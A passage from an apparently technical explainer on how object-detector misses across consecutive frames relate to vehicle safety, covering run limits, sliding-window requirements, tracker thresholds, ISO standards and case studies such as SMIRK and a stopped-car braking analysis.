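# Temporal Requirements on Learned Perception: What a Detector Must Get Right Across a Sequence of Frames

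## Frames, detections and tracks

An object detector is a program that takes one reading from a sensor, usually a camera image or a sweep of a laser scanner (lidar), and returns a list of the objects in it. In automated cars, drones and mobile robots, the detector is almost always a neural network trained on labelled examples, and it runs many times a second while the vehicle moves. Its errors are usually counted one reading at a time, but a temporal requirement limits them over a series of readings, for instance by capping how long an object may go undetected.

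A car approaching a stopped vehicle at 60 km/h, with a forward camera that takes 30 images a second (30 Hz), moves about 0.56 m between images. If the detector fails on one image, the car travels that distance without fresh information about the obstacle, which hardly matters when the obstacle is 60 m away. If it fails on thirty images in a row, the car travels 16.7 m. The distance travelled during each failure increases with slower sensors and higher speeds. Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating ViSafe*, flew a drone whose detector ran at 8 Hz against aircraft closing at up to 144 km/h, or 5 m per image.

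### From the sensor to the brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the architecture that dominated automated driving for more than two decades as a chain of separate modules, each with a specified interface to the next. The chain starts with the sensor, which delivers raw measurements and a time stamp. A camera image is a grid of brightness values and a lidar sweep is a cloud of points in space, with no objects identified yet in either.

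The detector turns the measurements into a short list of objects. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, each entry holds an object's position, orientation, shape and class, such as car or pedestrian. The network also gives each candidate object a confidence score, and the software discards candidates that score below a threshold chosen by developers. According to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the threshold is 0.35 for the standard lidar network and 0.2 for a camera network. A real pedestrian who scores 0.34 on the lidar network is therefore left off its list. Later modules cannot easily recover the pedestrian, because they never receive the image or point cloud that the detector used. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) criticizes modular systems in general because their interfaces often carry only a few descriptors, such as position and velocity, and errors accumulate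 from stage to stage.

A plain feedforward detector passes data once through a fixed series of layers and keeps no memory between frames. Given the same image twice, it returns the same list of detections. If it has detected a cyclist in a hundred frames, those detections have no influence on whether it detects the cyclist in the next one.

The tracker remembers objects between frames. It matches new detections to objects from earlier frames, gives each object an identity number and estimates its velocity, which no single camera image contains. Each object's track is a running estimate of where it is and how it moves. When detections are missing, the tracker can continue a track for a while by prediction. Autoware's tracker publishes its tracks ten times a second on a timer, so a late or lost detection does not by itself interrupt the output.

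A prediction module then forecasts where each tracked object will go over the next several seconds. The planner uses each object's class, shape and predicted path to choose a trajectory for the vehicle, and a controller converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The drone that Kapoor and colleagues built has a similar chain, but it ends in a safety controller that modifies the flight commands whenever the drone and an intruder are at risk of coming too close. This controller is active only while the detection and tracking module supplies information about the intruder, so the drone does not avoid an intruder that has no track.

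The detector is not always the only route from sensor to planner. Autoware also sends the planner a map of free and hidden space and the lidar points that remain after software has removed the ground, so an object that the detector misses may still appear as an unnamed obstacle. Much of the industry is also moving away from the modular chain. Nebot and Berrio Perez trace the shift to end-to-end driving, in which one network maps sensor input directly to steering and acceleration. Tesla replaced its modular software with such a network in 2024. A network of that kind need not produce a list of objects, and if it doesn't, nobody can count its misses directly. A requirement about misses therefore needs an explicit list of detections, whether from a separate module or from an intermediate stage of a larger network.

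### What counts as a miss

A frame is one time-stamped sensor reading given to the detector. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines a frame as the reading together with its output. A miss is a frame containing an object that the detector should find but that has no matching entry in the detector's list. A false detection is an entry that matches no real object.

To match a detector's boxes with hand-labelled ones, an evaluator has to decide how closely two boxes must coincide. A common measure is the overlap of the two boxes divided by the space they jointly cover. *VADet* (Huang, Abdelzad and colleagues, 2024) required a value of 0.7 for vehicles. Under that rule, a car that the detector found but placed a metre too far to the left can count as a miss. This may be too strict for emergency braking, where detecting an obstacle in roughly the right place is far better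 than not detecting it. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without the matching rule and score threshold used to calculate it.

Lowering the threshold lets the detector find more real objects, but it also produces more false detections, and a car that brakes for a false detection endangers whoever is driving behind it. *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) measured this tradeoff in a system that detects aircraft from the air. Adding a second network to reject false detections reduced them from 0.0111 to 0.0018 per image. At ten images a second, that is a change from one every nine seconds to about one a minute. Recall, the fraction of frames containing the object in which the system finds it, fell from 0.48 to 0.46.

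The per-frame miss rate is one minus recall. It is calculated only from frames that contain the object, so hours of empty road do not change it.

An encounter is one approach to one object, from the moment the detector should be able to find it until the object no longer matters. In the opening example, it begins when the stopped vehicle comes into usable range and ends when the car has stopped behind it or passed it. A run of misses is a series of consecutive frames in one encounter in which the detector misses the object. A run's position in the encounter matters as well as its length. Salay and colleagues point out that failing to detect a vehicle close ahead may be hazardous, while the same failure far away is benign.

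Stating temporal requirements exactly requires a record of detections over time. For a single object, the simplest record is a string with one digit per frame, 1 for a detection and 0 for a miss. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) calls this string a "detection vector" for a sign detector, and adds up its digits to decide whether the system has seen the sign often enough to accept it. A trace is a fuller, time-ordered record of what was present and what the detector found. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, formalise a similar record as a finite stream of frames. Frame *i* has a time stamp τ(*i*) and a set of objects, each with attributes such as class, position and confidence. The time stamps matter because sensors drop frames, so a run of five misses can last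 longer than five regular frame intervals.

A sequence property is a statement that is true or false of a whole trace and cannot be judged from one frame. One example is "No encounter contains a run of more than five misses." Another, from Hekmatnejad and colleagues, is that every newly detected object must receive a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. They consider frame-by-frame evaluation inadequate for a perception system that has to work in a vehicle. Salay and colleagues face the same mismatch in their safety argument for a lidar detector, because the detector works on single frames but the condition that leads to a crash is a pattern across many frames.

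### Two strips with the same recall

The table shows two encounters of ten frames each, with 1 for a detection and 0 for a miss.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Recall | Longest run of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Strip B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 4 |

Both strips have six detections and four misses, so any score built from per-frame recall is the same for both. The car at 60 km/h with a 30 Hz camera travels 0.56 m during the longest run of misses in strip A and 2.2 m during the longest run in strip B. If the tracker drops an object at its third consecutive miss, the track survives throughout strip A. On strip B, the tracker drops the object at frame 6 and has to start again when detections resume at frame 8, with no estimate of the object's velocity.

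The detector with higher recall can be the worse one for tracking. In the case Salay and colleagues analysed, the tracker loses an object after nine consecutive misses. Over an encounter of 100 frames, a detector with a recall of 0.9 will lose the track if its ten misses are consecutive, while one with a recall of 0.6 will keep it if it never misses more than three frames in a row. The scattered misses leave the tracker with fewer measurements and so a poorer estimate of position and speed, but the vehicle can still brake for the obstacle.

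On real data, the aircraft detector scored very differently on the two kinds of measure. Besides recall, Ghosh and colleagues computed an encounter detection rate, the share of encounters in which the system tracked the other aircraft consistently for at least three seconds before the distance fell below 2,000 feet (610 m). The complete system had a recall of 0.46 and an encounter detection rate of 0.96. Distance explains much of the gap. Recall stayed above 95% out to 700 m but fell beyond that, and a large share of the labelled aircraft were farther away. Most of the misses therefore came early, when there was still time to detect the aircraft.

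The second network, which rejects false detections, lowered recall but slightly raised the encounter detection rate, from 0.954 to 0.964. Although the rise is too small to support a strong conclusion, a team that tuned this system for recall alone would have turned the network off.

### Detectors that take several frames at once

Many current detectors combine information across frames, a technique called temporal fusion, instead of processing each frame independently. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) survey more than a dozen of them in *Progressive Bird's-Eye-View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving*. Temporal fusion is meant to improve accuracy, since an object hidden by a parked van now may have been visible half a second ago. *MVAT* (2025) notes that the gains are particularly large for hidden and distant objects.

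For lidar the simplest method is to pile up several sweeps and treat the pile as one. The vehicle has moved between sweeps, so the software first shifts the older points to where they would lie from the vehicle's present position. Huang and colleagues write the combined cloud at time τ as

$$P_\tau^{*} = \bigoplus_{i=0}^{n-1} P_{\tau-i}\,\big(T_\tau^{-1}T_{\tau-i}\big)^{\mathsf T}$$

where *P* is the cloud from one sweep, *T* is the vehicle's position and orientation at that sweep, *n* is the number of sweeps and the circled plus sign means joining the clouds into one. The correction handles the vehicle's own motion but not that of other objects. A parked car becomes denser and easier to recognise. A car driving at 10 m/s smears out over 15 m if the software joins sixteen sweeps taken at 10 Hz.

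The benefit of adding lidar sweeps therefore levels off. Huang and colleagues trained the same network separately for each number of sweeps. Its average precision for vehicles (a standard score out of 100) rose from 72.9 with three sweeps to 74.7 with eight, but only to 75.1 with sixteen. To address this, they choose the number of sweeps for each object based on its estimated speed and the number of lidar points on it. Those estimates come from the detector's output for the previous frame, so an object missed in one frame has no region of its own in the next.

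Other detectors store learned features instead of raw points. NVIDIA (2025) distributes StreamPETR, a camera detector that carries a compact internal description of each object from frame to frame, so it has memory even without a tracker.

For all these designs, "per frame" refers to the output. The detector returns one list for each new sensor reading, and a miss belongs to the time stamp of the newest reading, even though older readings contributed to it. If the input is a sliding window of *n* frames, two successive lists share all but one of their inputs, and one bad reading can affect *n* lists in a row. Software documentation sometimes uses "frame" ambiguously. In the documentation for TIER IV's *autoware lidar transfusion*, one setting gives the number of past frames "to be considered as same input frame", with a default of one.

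The ten-frame strips leave three questions open. The first is how long a requirement on a sequence should let a run of misses last, at a given point in the encounter, so that the vehicle can still stop. The second is how low the miss rate in each frame must be to meet that limit, and what one must assume about how misses cluster to calculate it. The third is how to prove that a particular network meets the limit, when the established methods of neural network verification prove statements about one input at a time.

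## How long a miss may last before it is dangerous

A run of misses is dangerous when it leaves the vehicle in a situation from which it can no longer recover. For a car approaching a stopped vehicle, this happens when even full braking would not prevent a collision. Until then, a late detection still helps. Engineers can therefore limit how long the detector may miss an object by working back from the last moment at which braking would prevent a collision, allowing for the time the brakes and tracker take to respond.

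### A scenario paired with a sequence of misses

Salay and colleagues formalise this idea as a hazardous misperception pattern, which has two parts. One is a driving scenario in which some possible behaviour of the vehicle would end in a crash. The other is a condition on the sequence of perception errors, chosen to pick out the sequences that cause that behaviour. They represent a drive *d* as a series of snapshots of the vehicle and its surroundings, one per frame, and define the pattern as

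$$\mathrm{HMP}(d)\iff \mathrm{HBSS}(d)\,\wedge\,\exists\, d'\subseteq d:\ \mathrm{MP}(d')$$

where HBSS (hazardous behaviour sensitive scenario) is the condition on the scenario and MP (misperception pattern) is the condition on the errors. A drive fits the pattern if the scenario holds and the errors occur somewhere within it.

The same errors can be harmless in another scenario. A detector does no harm if it loses a parked car for three seconds while its vehicle waits at a red light. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) is based on the same point, that perception errors can cause collisions only in critical driving situations.

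In one of Salay and colleagues' examples, a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. If the detector misses an approaching vehicle for several frames, the planner may treat the road as clear and start the turn. Fewer missed frames may be enough to cause this when the oncoming vehicle is moving faster. To find such patterns systematically, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2024) extend fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to combinations of causes. In their version, one of the causes can be a sequence of errors.

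### The stopped car

Salay and colleagues work out one pattern in full, for a car that comes up behind a stopped vehicle. The car's top speed is 11.11 m/s (40 km/h). It brakes at 2.01 m/s² for comfort and 2.86 m/s² in an emergency, and its lidar detector processes 10 frames a second. The driving policy is to stop comfortably 4 m short of the obstacle, so at top speed the car has to start braking at a distance of

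$$x=\frac{v^2}{2a_{\text{comf}}}+4=\frac{11.11^2}{2\times 2.01}+4\approx 34.7\ \text{m}$$

Emergency braking from the same speed takes 21.6 m. At any later moment, a car moving at speed *v* can still avoid the collision if its remaining distance is at least *v*²/(2 × 2.86).

Suppose the tracker loses the stopped vehicle while the car is braking. The planner treats the road as clear, and the car stops braking and speeds up again, in the worst case at its maximum acceleration of 3.02 m/s². Salay and colleagues used equations of motion and simulation to search for the shortest interruption of braking that leads to a crash. The shortest they found lasted 0.48 s and started 19.65 m from the stopped vehicle.

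The result can be checked by hand. A car that has braked comfortably is down to 7.9 m/s with 19.65 m left. If it then accelerates for 0.48 s, it covers 4.2 m and reaches 9.4 m/s. It now has 15.5 m left and needs 15.4 m to stop, so almost no margin remains. An interruption can last longer at the start of braking, because the car has more distance left and is already at its top speed, and near the end, because the car is moving slowly.

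At 10 frames a second, 0.48 s is 4.8 frame intervals, which Salay and colleagues round up to five frames. Their tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, and until then the car keeps braking for the stopped vehicle's predicted position. A crash therefore requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 misses. About 1.4 s pass between the first miss and the moment a crash becomes unavoidable, and the car brakes for the first 0.9 s.

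The sum may be one frame too high. If the tracker drops the vehicle as soon as the ninth missed frame arrives, braking stops at frame 9. If the detector then misses frames 10 to 13 and finds the vehicle in frame 14, braking has been off for 0.5 s after only 13 misses. Whether the answer is 13 or 14 depends on when the tracker's output changes, so a written requirement would have to specify that timing.

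### Why the misses need not be consecutive

Salay and colleagues finally adopt the condition that the detector misses the vehicle ahead in at least 14 frames, anywhere in the encounter. The misses need not be consecutive, because some interrupted sequences are also hazardous. Suppose the detector misses the vehicle for twelve frames, detects it in one, and misses it for another twelve. Braking stops twice for about 0.3 s, and the second time the car is closer to the vehicle ahead. Neither interruption is long enough to cause a crash by itself, but the two together might be, depending on how hard the car brakes in between.

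The condition also covers harmless sequences. Two separate groups of nine misses total 18, but each group is only just long enough for the tracker to drop the track before a detection restores it, so braking continues almost without a break. Evenly scattered misses can also exceed the limit. A full stop from 11.11 m/s takes about 55 frames, so a detector that misses the vehicle in every second frame misses it about 27 times, yet the tracker keeps the track throughout.

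In this analysis, a crash therefore requires at least 14 misses, but 14 misses do not always cause one. To bound the crash probability, Salay and colleagues assume that every encounter with 14 or more misses ends in a crash, accepting that this overcounts crashes. The count is easy to check and conservative, but using it as a requirement would rule out some detectors that are safe with this tracker.

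Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, reused the case for a camera detector. They kept the nine misses for the tracker and the five for the crash, but in their evaluation they counted a single missed car in the region ahead as hazardous. That is far stricter than the 14 misses in their own description of the scenario, so their hazard rate cannot be compared directly with the lidar detector's.

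### Changing the assumptions

The figure of 14 depends on one combination of vehicle, tracker and sensor. The table gives the results of changing one assumption at a time, with the same equations of motion and the worst starting point for the interruption.

| Assumption changed | Shortest dangerous interruption | In frames | Misses, including the tracker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 s | 5 | 14 |
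| Top speed of 60 km/h | 0.48 s | 5 | 14 |
| Emergency braking of 6 m/s² | 0.84 s | 9 | 18 |
| Emergency braking of 2.2 m/s² | 0.25 s | 3 | 12 |
| Car holds its speed when it loses the vehicle | 1.09 s | 11 | 20 |
| Tracker drops an object after 3 misses | 0.48 s | 5 | 8 |
| 20 frames a second | 0.48 s | 10 | 19 |

If the planner holds the car's speed instead of accelerating when the obstacle disappears from its list, the time available more than doubles. This gains more time than doubling the strength of the brakes, and it requires no change to the detector.

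A higher top speed has no effect in the table because the driving policy makes the car start braking earlier, at 73 m instead of 35 m, so the last part of the approach is the same as at the lower speed. This works only if the detector can find a stopped vehicle at 73 m. If its range is 60 m, a car at 40 km/h has 3.5 s before it must begin emergency braking, while a car at 60 km/h has only 0.7 s.

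The tracker can compensate for missed detections only if it has already tracked the object. If the detector misses the stopped vehicle from 34.7 m onward, the car, traveling at 11.11 m/s, reaches the emergency braking distance of 21.6 m after 1.18 s, so 12 misses are enough to cause a crash. The threshold of 14 therefore holds only if the tracker already has the vehicle when braking should start. This is a reasonable assumption on an open road, where the lidar has probably detected the vehicle from farther away, but it fails when something blocks the view. If a truck changes lanes and reveals the stopped vehicle at 25 m, the car has 0.3 s before it must brake, and four misses are too many. If the vehicle is revealed at less than 21.6 m, even immediate detection is too late, and only a lower speed could have prevented the crash.

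### From seconds to frames

The laws of motion set a limit in seconds. The number of frames follows from it only after engineers have chosen a sensor and a tracker and subtracted any delays. For a single unbroken run, the smallest dangerous number of misses is

$$N=n_{\text{trk}}+\lceil f\,(T-D)\rceil$$

where *T* is the shortest dangerous interruption in seconds, *D* is the delay to subtract, *f* is the frame rate and *n*<sub>trk</sub> is the number of misses after which the tracker drops the object. The brackets mean rounding up. The longest run that a requirement can allow is *N* − 1.

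How much delay to subtract depends on the situation. In the middle of an encounter, only the extra time needed to resume braking counts, because a constant delay between the sensor and the brakes postpones their release and reapplication equally and so doesn't lengthen the interruption. For example, if the tracker accepts a new object only after three detections, braking resumes two frames late. This leaves 0.28 s of the 0.48 s and reduces the dangerous number of misses from 14 to 12.

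If the system has not yet detected an object, the full delay between the sensor reading and the brakes reduces the time a miss can safely last. With a delay of 0.3 s, the 1.18 s in the example above shrinks to 0.88 s, and nine misses are enough to be dangerous.

A limit stated only in frames can be misleading when the hardware changes. According to the table, doubling the sensor's frame rate raises the number of tolerable misses from 14 to 19, but the time from the first miss to the point of no return falls from about 1.4 s to 0.9 s. This is because the tracker's nine-frame wait now lasts 0.45 s instead of 0.9 s. To keep the original tolerance, the developers would have to double the tracker's setting to 18 frames.

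### Time limits in the ISO standards

Car makers already work with a time limit of this kind. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines a fault-tolerant time interval. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, give the definition as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event, assuming that no safety mechanism intervenes. According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), the total time to detect the fault and bring the system to a safe state must be shorter than this interval.

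If the first miss counts as the fault, the interval in the stopped-car case is about 1.4 s. In general, the end of this interval is harder to determine than its start. Jones and colleagues note that engineers can record the moment of a fault exactly but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from quantities such as distance, relative speed and acceleration, with a threshold for each type of hazard. The interval is then the shortest measured time between injecting a fault and reaching the threshold. Salay and colleagues' braking criterion doesn't need a threshold of this kind, but it applies to only one scenario. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 requires engineers to identify the interval and divide it up, but gives very little guidance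 on how to do so.

The comparison with misses fails because a miss may not count as a "fault". The guideline part of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems. A network that runs as its developers built it and still misses a car has not malfunctioned in this sense. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a second standard, ISO 21448, as filling this gap, since it covers hazards from functions that work as designed but not well enough. However, an article in the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International points out that ISO 21448 has no equivalent of the fault-tolerant time interval. Misses also differ from faults in practice, because many faults set off a diagnostic alarm, while a missed car usually produces no signal unless another sensor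 detects it.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a specification for learned components. It extends both older standards and has a chapter on deriving safety requirements for AI systems, but it leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle level. According to its introduction, AI applications are too varied and change too fast for detailed product requirements.

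In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through an example for a camera that detects stop signs. He starts with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and converts it into a probability of missing any one sign. The system architect then uses the frame rate and the decision software to specify how many frames of detection each sign needs. Top speed and worst-case braking determine how far away the vehicle must detect the sign. The resulting requirement is to detect stop signs correctly in 95% of frames in which a stop sign on the vehicle's path is within 80 m.

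This reasoning is close to that in the stopped-car case until the last step, where the requirement becomes a per-frame rate and no longer specifies how many detections each sign needs. If evaluators pool the frames from many signs, a detector can meet the 95% requirement while missing one sign in twenty completely. Even if they apply the rate to each sign separately, the number of misses it permits depends on the car's speed and the frame rate. A car at 60 km/h covers the last 80 m in 4.8 s, or 144 frames at 30 Hz, so the detector may miss the sign in seven of them. Seven consecutive misses would last less than a quarter of a second.

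## Runs, windows, delays and changing labels

A requirement such as "95% of frames" does not specify how the misses may be distributed within an encounter. Engineers can control that with four kinds of requirement. A run limit caps the number of consecutive misses. A window requirement caps the number of misses, consecutive or not, in any stretch of a fixed number of frames. A first-detection deadline sets the latest frame, time or distance at which the detector must first detect an object. A stability requirement limits how often the class label or identity number may change for an object the system has already found.

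### Exact definitions

For one encounter, let $x_i$ be the digit for frame $i$ in the string of detections (1) and misses (0). A run limit of $R$ means that any $R+1$ consecutive frames include at least one detection. A window requirement of $m$ misses in $n$ frames means that

$$\sum_{j=i}^{i+n-1}(1-x_j)\le m\quad\text{for every starting frame } i$$

A first-detection deadline of $d$ frames means that at least one of $x_1,\dots,x_d$ is 1. Stability depends on the label the system gives the object in each frame, which this string doesn't record. The strictest stability requirement forbids any label change after the first detection, and milder ones allow a certain number of changes per second. Identity numbers come from the tracker, so a limit on how often they change applies to the detector and tracker together.

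*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets time and frame limits for a system that keeps a car in the centre of its motorway lane. The error in the car's estimated sideways position may exceed 0.66 m for at most 143 consecutive frames, and the network must not go 94 consecutive frames without finding lane markings. The tracker may extrapolate old markings for at most 0.94 s. The detection and extrapolation limits match if the camera takes 100 images a second. At the assumed speed of 31 m/s, the car covers 29 m in 0.94 s.

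Window requirements come from real-time computing, where a processor has to finish recurring jobs by set deadlines. Bernat, Burns and Llamosí (2001), in *Weakly hard real-time systems*, introduced the term "weakly hard" for systems that tolerate a clearly specified degree of missed deadlines, and defined four constraints for them. The survey *Weakly Hard Real-Time Model for Control Systems* (2023) restates them:

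- In any *m* consecutive jobs, at least *n* meet their deadlines.
- In any *m* consecutive jobs, at least *n* in a row meet their deadlines.
- In any *m* consecutive jobs, at most *n* miss their deadlines.
- The task never misses *n* deadlines in a row.

Replacing "deadline met" with "object detected" turns the last two constraints into a window requirement and a run limit. The number in the run constraint is the length of the shortest forbidden run, so a run limit of 13 corresponds to "never 14 in a row". The constraint on consecutive successes matters when a later component needs several detections in a row before it reacts. A detector that finds an object only in every second frame never produces two detections in a row.

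Engineers can enforce such constraints on a processor. *Global Scheduling of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Tasks using Job-Level Priority Classes* (Moyano, Hammadeh and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that raises the priority of a task's next job after a missed deadline, which makes a second miss less likely. Engineers have no similar control over whether a network finds a pedestrian in the next image, so they have to show by testing or proof that a detector meets its window requirement.

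### Which requirement implies which

Bernat and colleagues also worked out when one constraint is harder than another, meaning that every sequence that meets the harder constraint also meets the other. A window requirement of at most *m* misses in any *n* consecutive frames is harder than a run limit of *m*, because *m* + 1 consecutive misses would all fall inside one window. A run limit of *R* is harder than a first-detection deadline of *R* + 1 frames, if counting starts at the first frame of the encounter. Neither implication holds in reverse, and a requirement on detections alone does not constrain the labels.

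The table shows five encounters, each ten frames long. P is a detection labelled as a pedestrian, B is a detection of the same person labelled as a bicycle, and a dash is a miss.

| Sequence | Run limit of 2 | At most 2 misses in any 5 frames | First detection by frame 3 | Label never changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P – P P – P P P – P | met | met | met | met |
| P – – P – – P – – P | met | broken | met | met |
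| P P P – – – – P P P | broken | broken | met | met |
| – – – – P P P P P P | broken | broken | broken | met |
| P B P B B P P B P P | met | met | met | broken |

If the only requirement is a run limit of 2, meaning at most two consecutive misses, a detector could miss an object in two thirds of all frames indefinitely, as it does in the second row.

The length of a window matters as much as the percentage of misses it allows. Limits of 1 miss in 5 frames, 2 in 10 and 20 in 100 all allow 20%. A detector that meets the 1-in-5 limit also meets the 2-in-10 limit, because any ten frames divide into two groups of five. But the sequence 1110011111, where 0 is a miss, meets the 2-in-10 limit and breaks the 1-in-5 limit. A limit of 20 in 100 allows 20 consecutive misses, and at 30 frames per second a car moving at 60 km/h travels 11 m in that time.

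As Moyano and colleagues point out, a window constraint does not specify whether the misses it allows may be consecutive. Engineers who want to limit both the total number of misses and the longest run have to write two requirements, for example at most four misses in any ten frames and at most two in a row. *WeaklyHard.jl* (Vreman, Pates and Maggio, 2022) presents software that analyses such combinations for all four types of constraint.

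A window requirement can fail to cover short encounters. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 0.4 s before the car arrives, a 10 Hz camera takes only four images, so a five-frame window is never complete. The formula above is then satisfied even if the detector missed the pedestrian in all four. Counting incomplete windows or adding a first-detection deadline fixes this.

The first detection also needs its own deadline when the time available at the start of an encounter is shorter than the run of missed frames the system can tolerate later. In the stopped-car case, a run limit of 13 was enough once the tracker had found the vehicle ahead. But the same limit would allow the first detection to come in the fourteenth frame, which is ten frames too late if a truck reveals the vehicle at 25 m.

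### One frame in five

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, combined a deadline with a window requirement. Their example is a car with a 30 Hz camera approaching a pedestrian crossing. By the time the car is 50 m away, the detector must identify every pedestrian on the crossing or within a metre of it. They assume that comfortable braking on a damp road slows the car by about 20 km/h per second, and conclude that a car at 60 km/h needs around 50 m to stop. But at that rate it would stop in 3 s and 25 m, so the deadline leaves another 25 m, or 1.5 s at 60 km/h, for processing and for the brakes to respond.

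Their window requirement is that the detector should not miss any object in more than 1 in 5 frames of a video sequence. They tolerate some misses because the car's limited computing power may prevent the network from identifying every object in every frame, and because the component that receives its output ignores changes that last a single frame.

This explanation supports a run limit of one, but it doesn't explain the five-frame window. If the next component bridges every gap of one frame, it can keep a pedestrian whom the detector finds only in alternate frames, though this sequence breaks the 1-in-5 rule. A longer window may still be useful, because a component that ignores single-frame changes may also ignore a detection that lasts only one frame. A pedestrian who is first detected in alternate frames would then never appear in its output. The 1-in-5 rule prevents this by requiring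 at least four detections between any two misses. But Gauerhof and colleagues don't make this argument or derive the number in any other way.

The wording leaves it unclear whether the five frames form a sliding window or a fixed block. The survey of weakly hard systems gives an equivalent sliding-window example, in which a task must meet four of any five deadlines. The pattern 11011 is acceptable, but if the task misses its next deadline, the last five results are 10110 and the task has failed. With fixed blocks of five, the sequence 11110 01111 passes because each block contains one miss, although the two misses are consecutive.

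The rule could also describe an average over the whole approach. A car at 60 km/h covers the last 50 m in 3 s, or 90 frames. An average of 1 miss in 5 frames would allow 18 misses, and if these were consecutive, the car would travel 10 m without detecting the pedestrian.

The result also depends on whether evaluators count each pedestrian separately. Suppose five people are on the crossing and the detector finds four of them in every frame but never finds the fifth. If evaluators count all five together, the detector has missed exactly 1 in 5. The phrase "any object" suggests that Gauerhof and colleagues meant the rule to apply to each pedestrian. For the rest of the rule, the sliding window is the safer reading.

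Gauerhof and colleagues largely dropped the rule's time element in the later stages of their work. They interpreted the rule as a general requirement to avoid missed detections, and derived from it a requirement that labelers mark every pedestrian in the training images correctly. They then trained a network on JAAD, a public collection of driving videos. Its average miss rate was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, who are generally farther away. A detector that meets the 1-in-5 rule can miss no more than about 20% of frames in a long encounter. The reported miss rates are averages over several rates of false detection, so they don't show how the network would perform at a single confidence threshold. JAAD's labels follow each pedestrian from frame to frame, but Gauerhof and colleagues had no software for checking the rule and left this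 to future work.

### The emergency-braking version

SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a full safety case for SMIRK's learned detector in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, including an adapted version of the 1-in-5 rule. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images from a 10 Hz camera, the detector may miss each pedestrian within 80 m in at most one of the five.

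This version specifies the frame rate, distance and sequence length. SMIRK's simulated roads never contain more than one pedestrian, so several pedestrians can't be counted together. But five frames now last 0.5 s instead of 0.17 s, and a car at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h travels 1.9 m between frames.

The 99% qualification is a bigger change because it doesn't limit the number of misses in the remaining 1% of sequences. As in Hawkins's stop-sign example, a detector could pass while missing some objects completely. If all the encounters were equally long, it could completely miss one pedestrian in a hundred.

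To test the requirement, Borg and colleagues slid a five-frame window along each recorded sequence and counted the windows with two or more misses. They did this for the detector alone and for the detector followed by an anomaly check. The check rejects objects that do not resemble the training images, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone.

| Test images | Failing windows, detector alone | Failing windows, with anomaly check |
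|---|---|---|
| Developers' internal test | 0.21% | 0.24% |
| Independent verification | 0.13% | 2.3% |

They concluded that SMIRK met the requirement, but they compared these results with a limit of 3%, and the written requirement allows only 1%. Under the 1% limit, the detector alone passes both tests, but the combination that SMIRK actually uses fails the independent test.

The anomaly check caused this failure. It raised the number of misses within 80 m from 210 to 2,972, and 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses involved one of the three simulated pedestrians, a male road worker. Many of the misses must have been close together, because this test produced 3,499 failing windows and misses at least five frames apart produce none. It is unclear how long the runs of misses lasted, since a window with two misses counts the same as one with five. The car also stood still while the pedestrian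 moved, so the recordings don't reproduce an approach.

In operation, SMIRK follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". Once the check has rejected an object, the system ignores it in every later frame. One wrong rejection therefore causes a run of misses that lasts for the rest of the encounter. A run limit would forbid this, but the 99% requirement permits it if it is rare.

Borg and colleagues also require SMIRK to recognise a pedestrian when its radar estimates less than 4 s to a collision. In all 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity. It still hit the pedestrian in two, where the pedestrian started only 20 m and 15 m from the car.

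### Gap length against detection rate

In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) tested how much the arrangement of misses affects a complete driving system. They used Apollo 3.5, a version of Baidu's open-source driving software, with the LGSVL simulator. They gave Apollo's planning software the true list of objects with deliberate errors added, instead of processing simulated camera images.

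In their first set of experiments, the automated car approached another vehicle and followed it to a red light. The other vehicle drove at an average of 7, 10 or 15 m/s. A random process with two states, "detected" and "missed", determined when it disappeared from Apollo's list. If the process moves from detected to missed with probability *a* in each frame, and back with probability *b*, then

$$\text{detection rate}=\frac{b}{a+b},\qquad \text{mean gap}=\frac{1}{b}\ \text{frames}$$

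Halving both probabilities leaves the detection rate unchanged but doubles the average length of a gap. Piazzoni and colleagues could therefore vary the detection rate and the gap length separately. They tried detection rates from 0 to 100% and average times of up to 10 s in each state, and ran each experiment at least 30 times.

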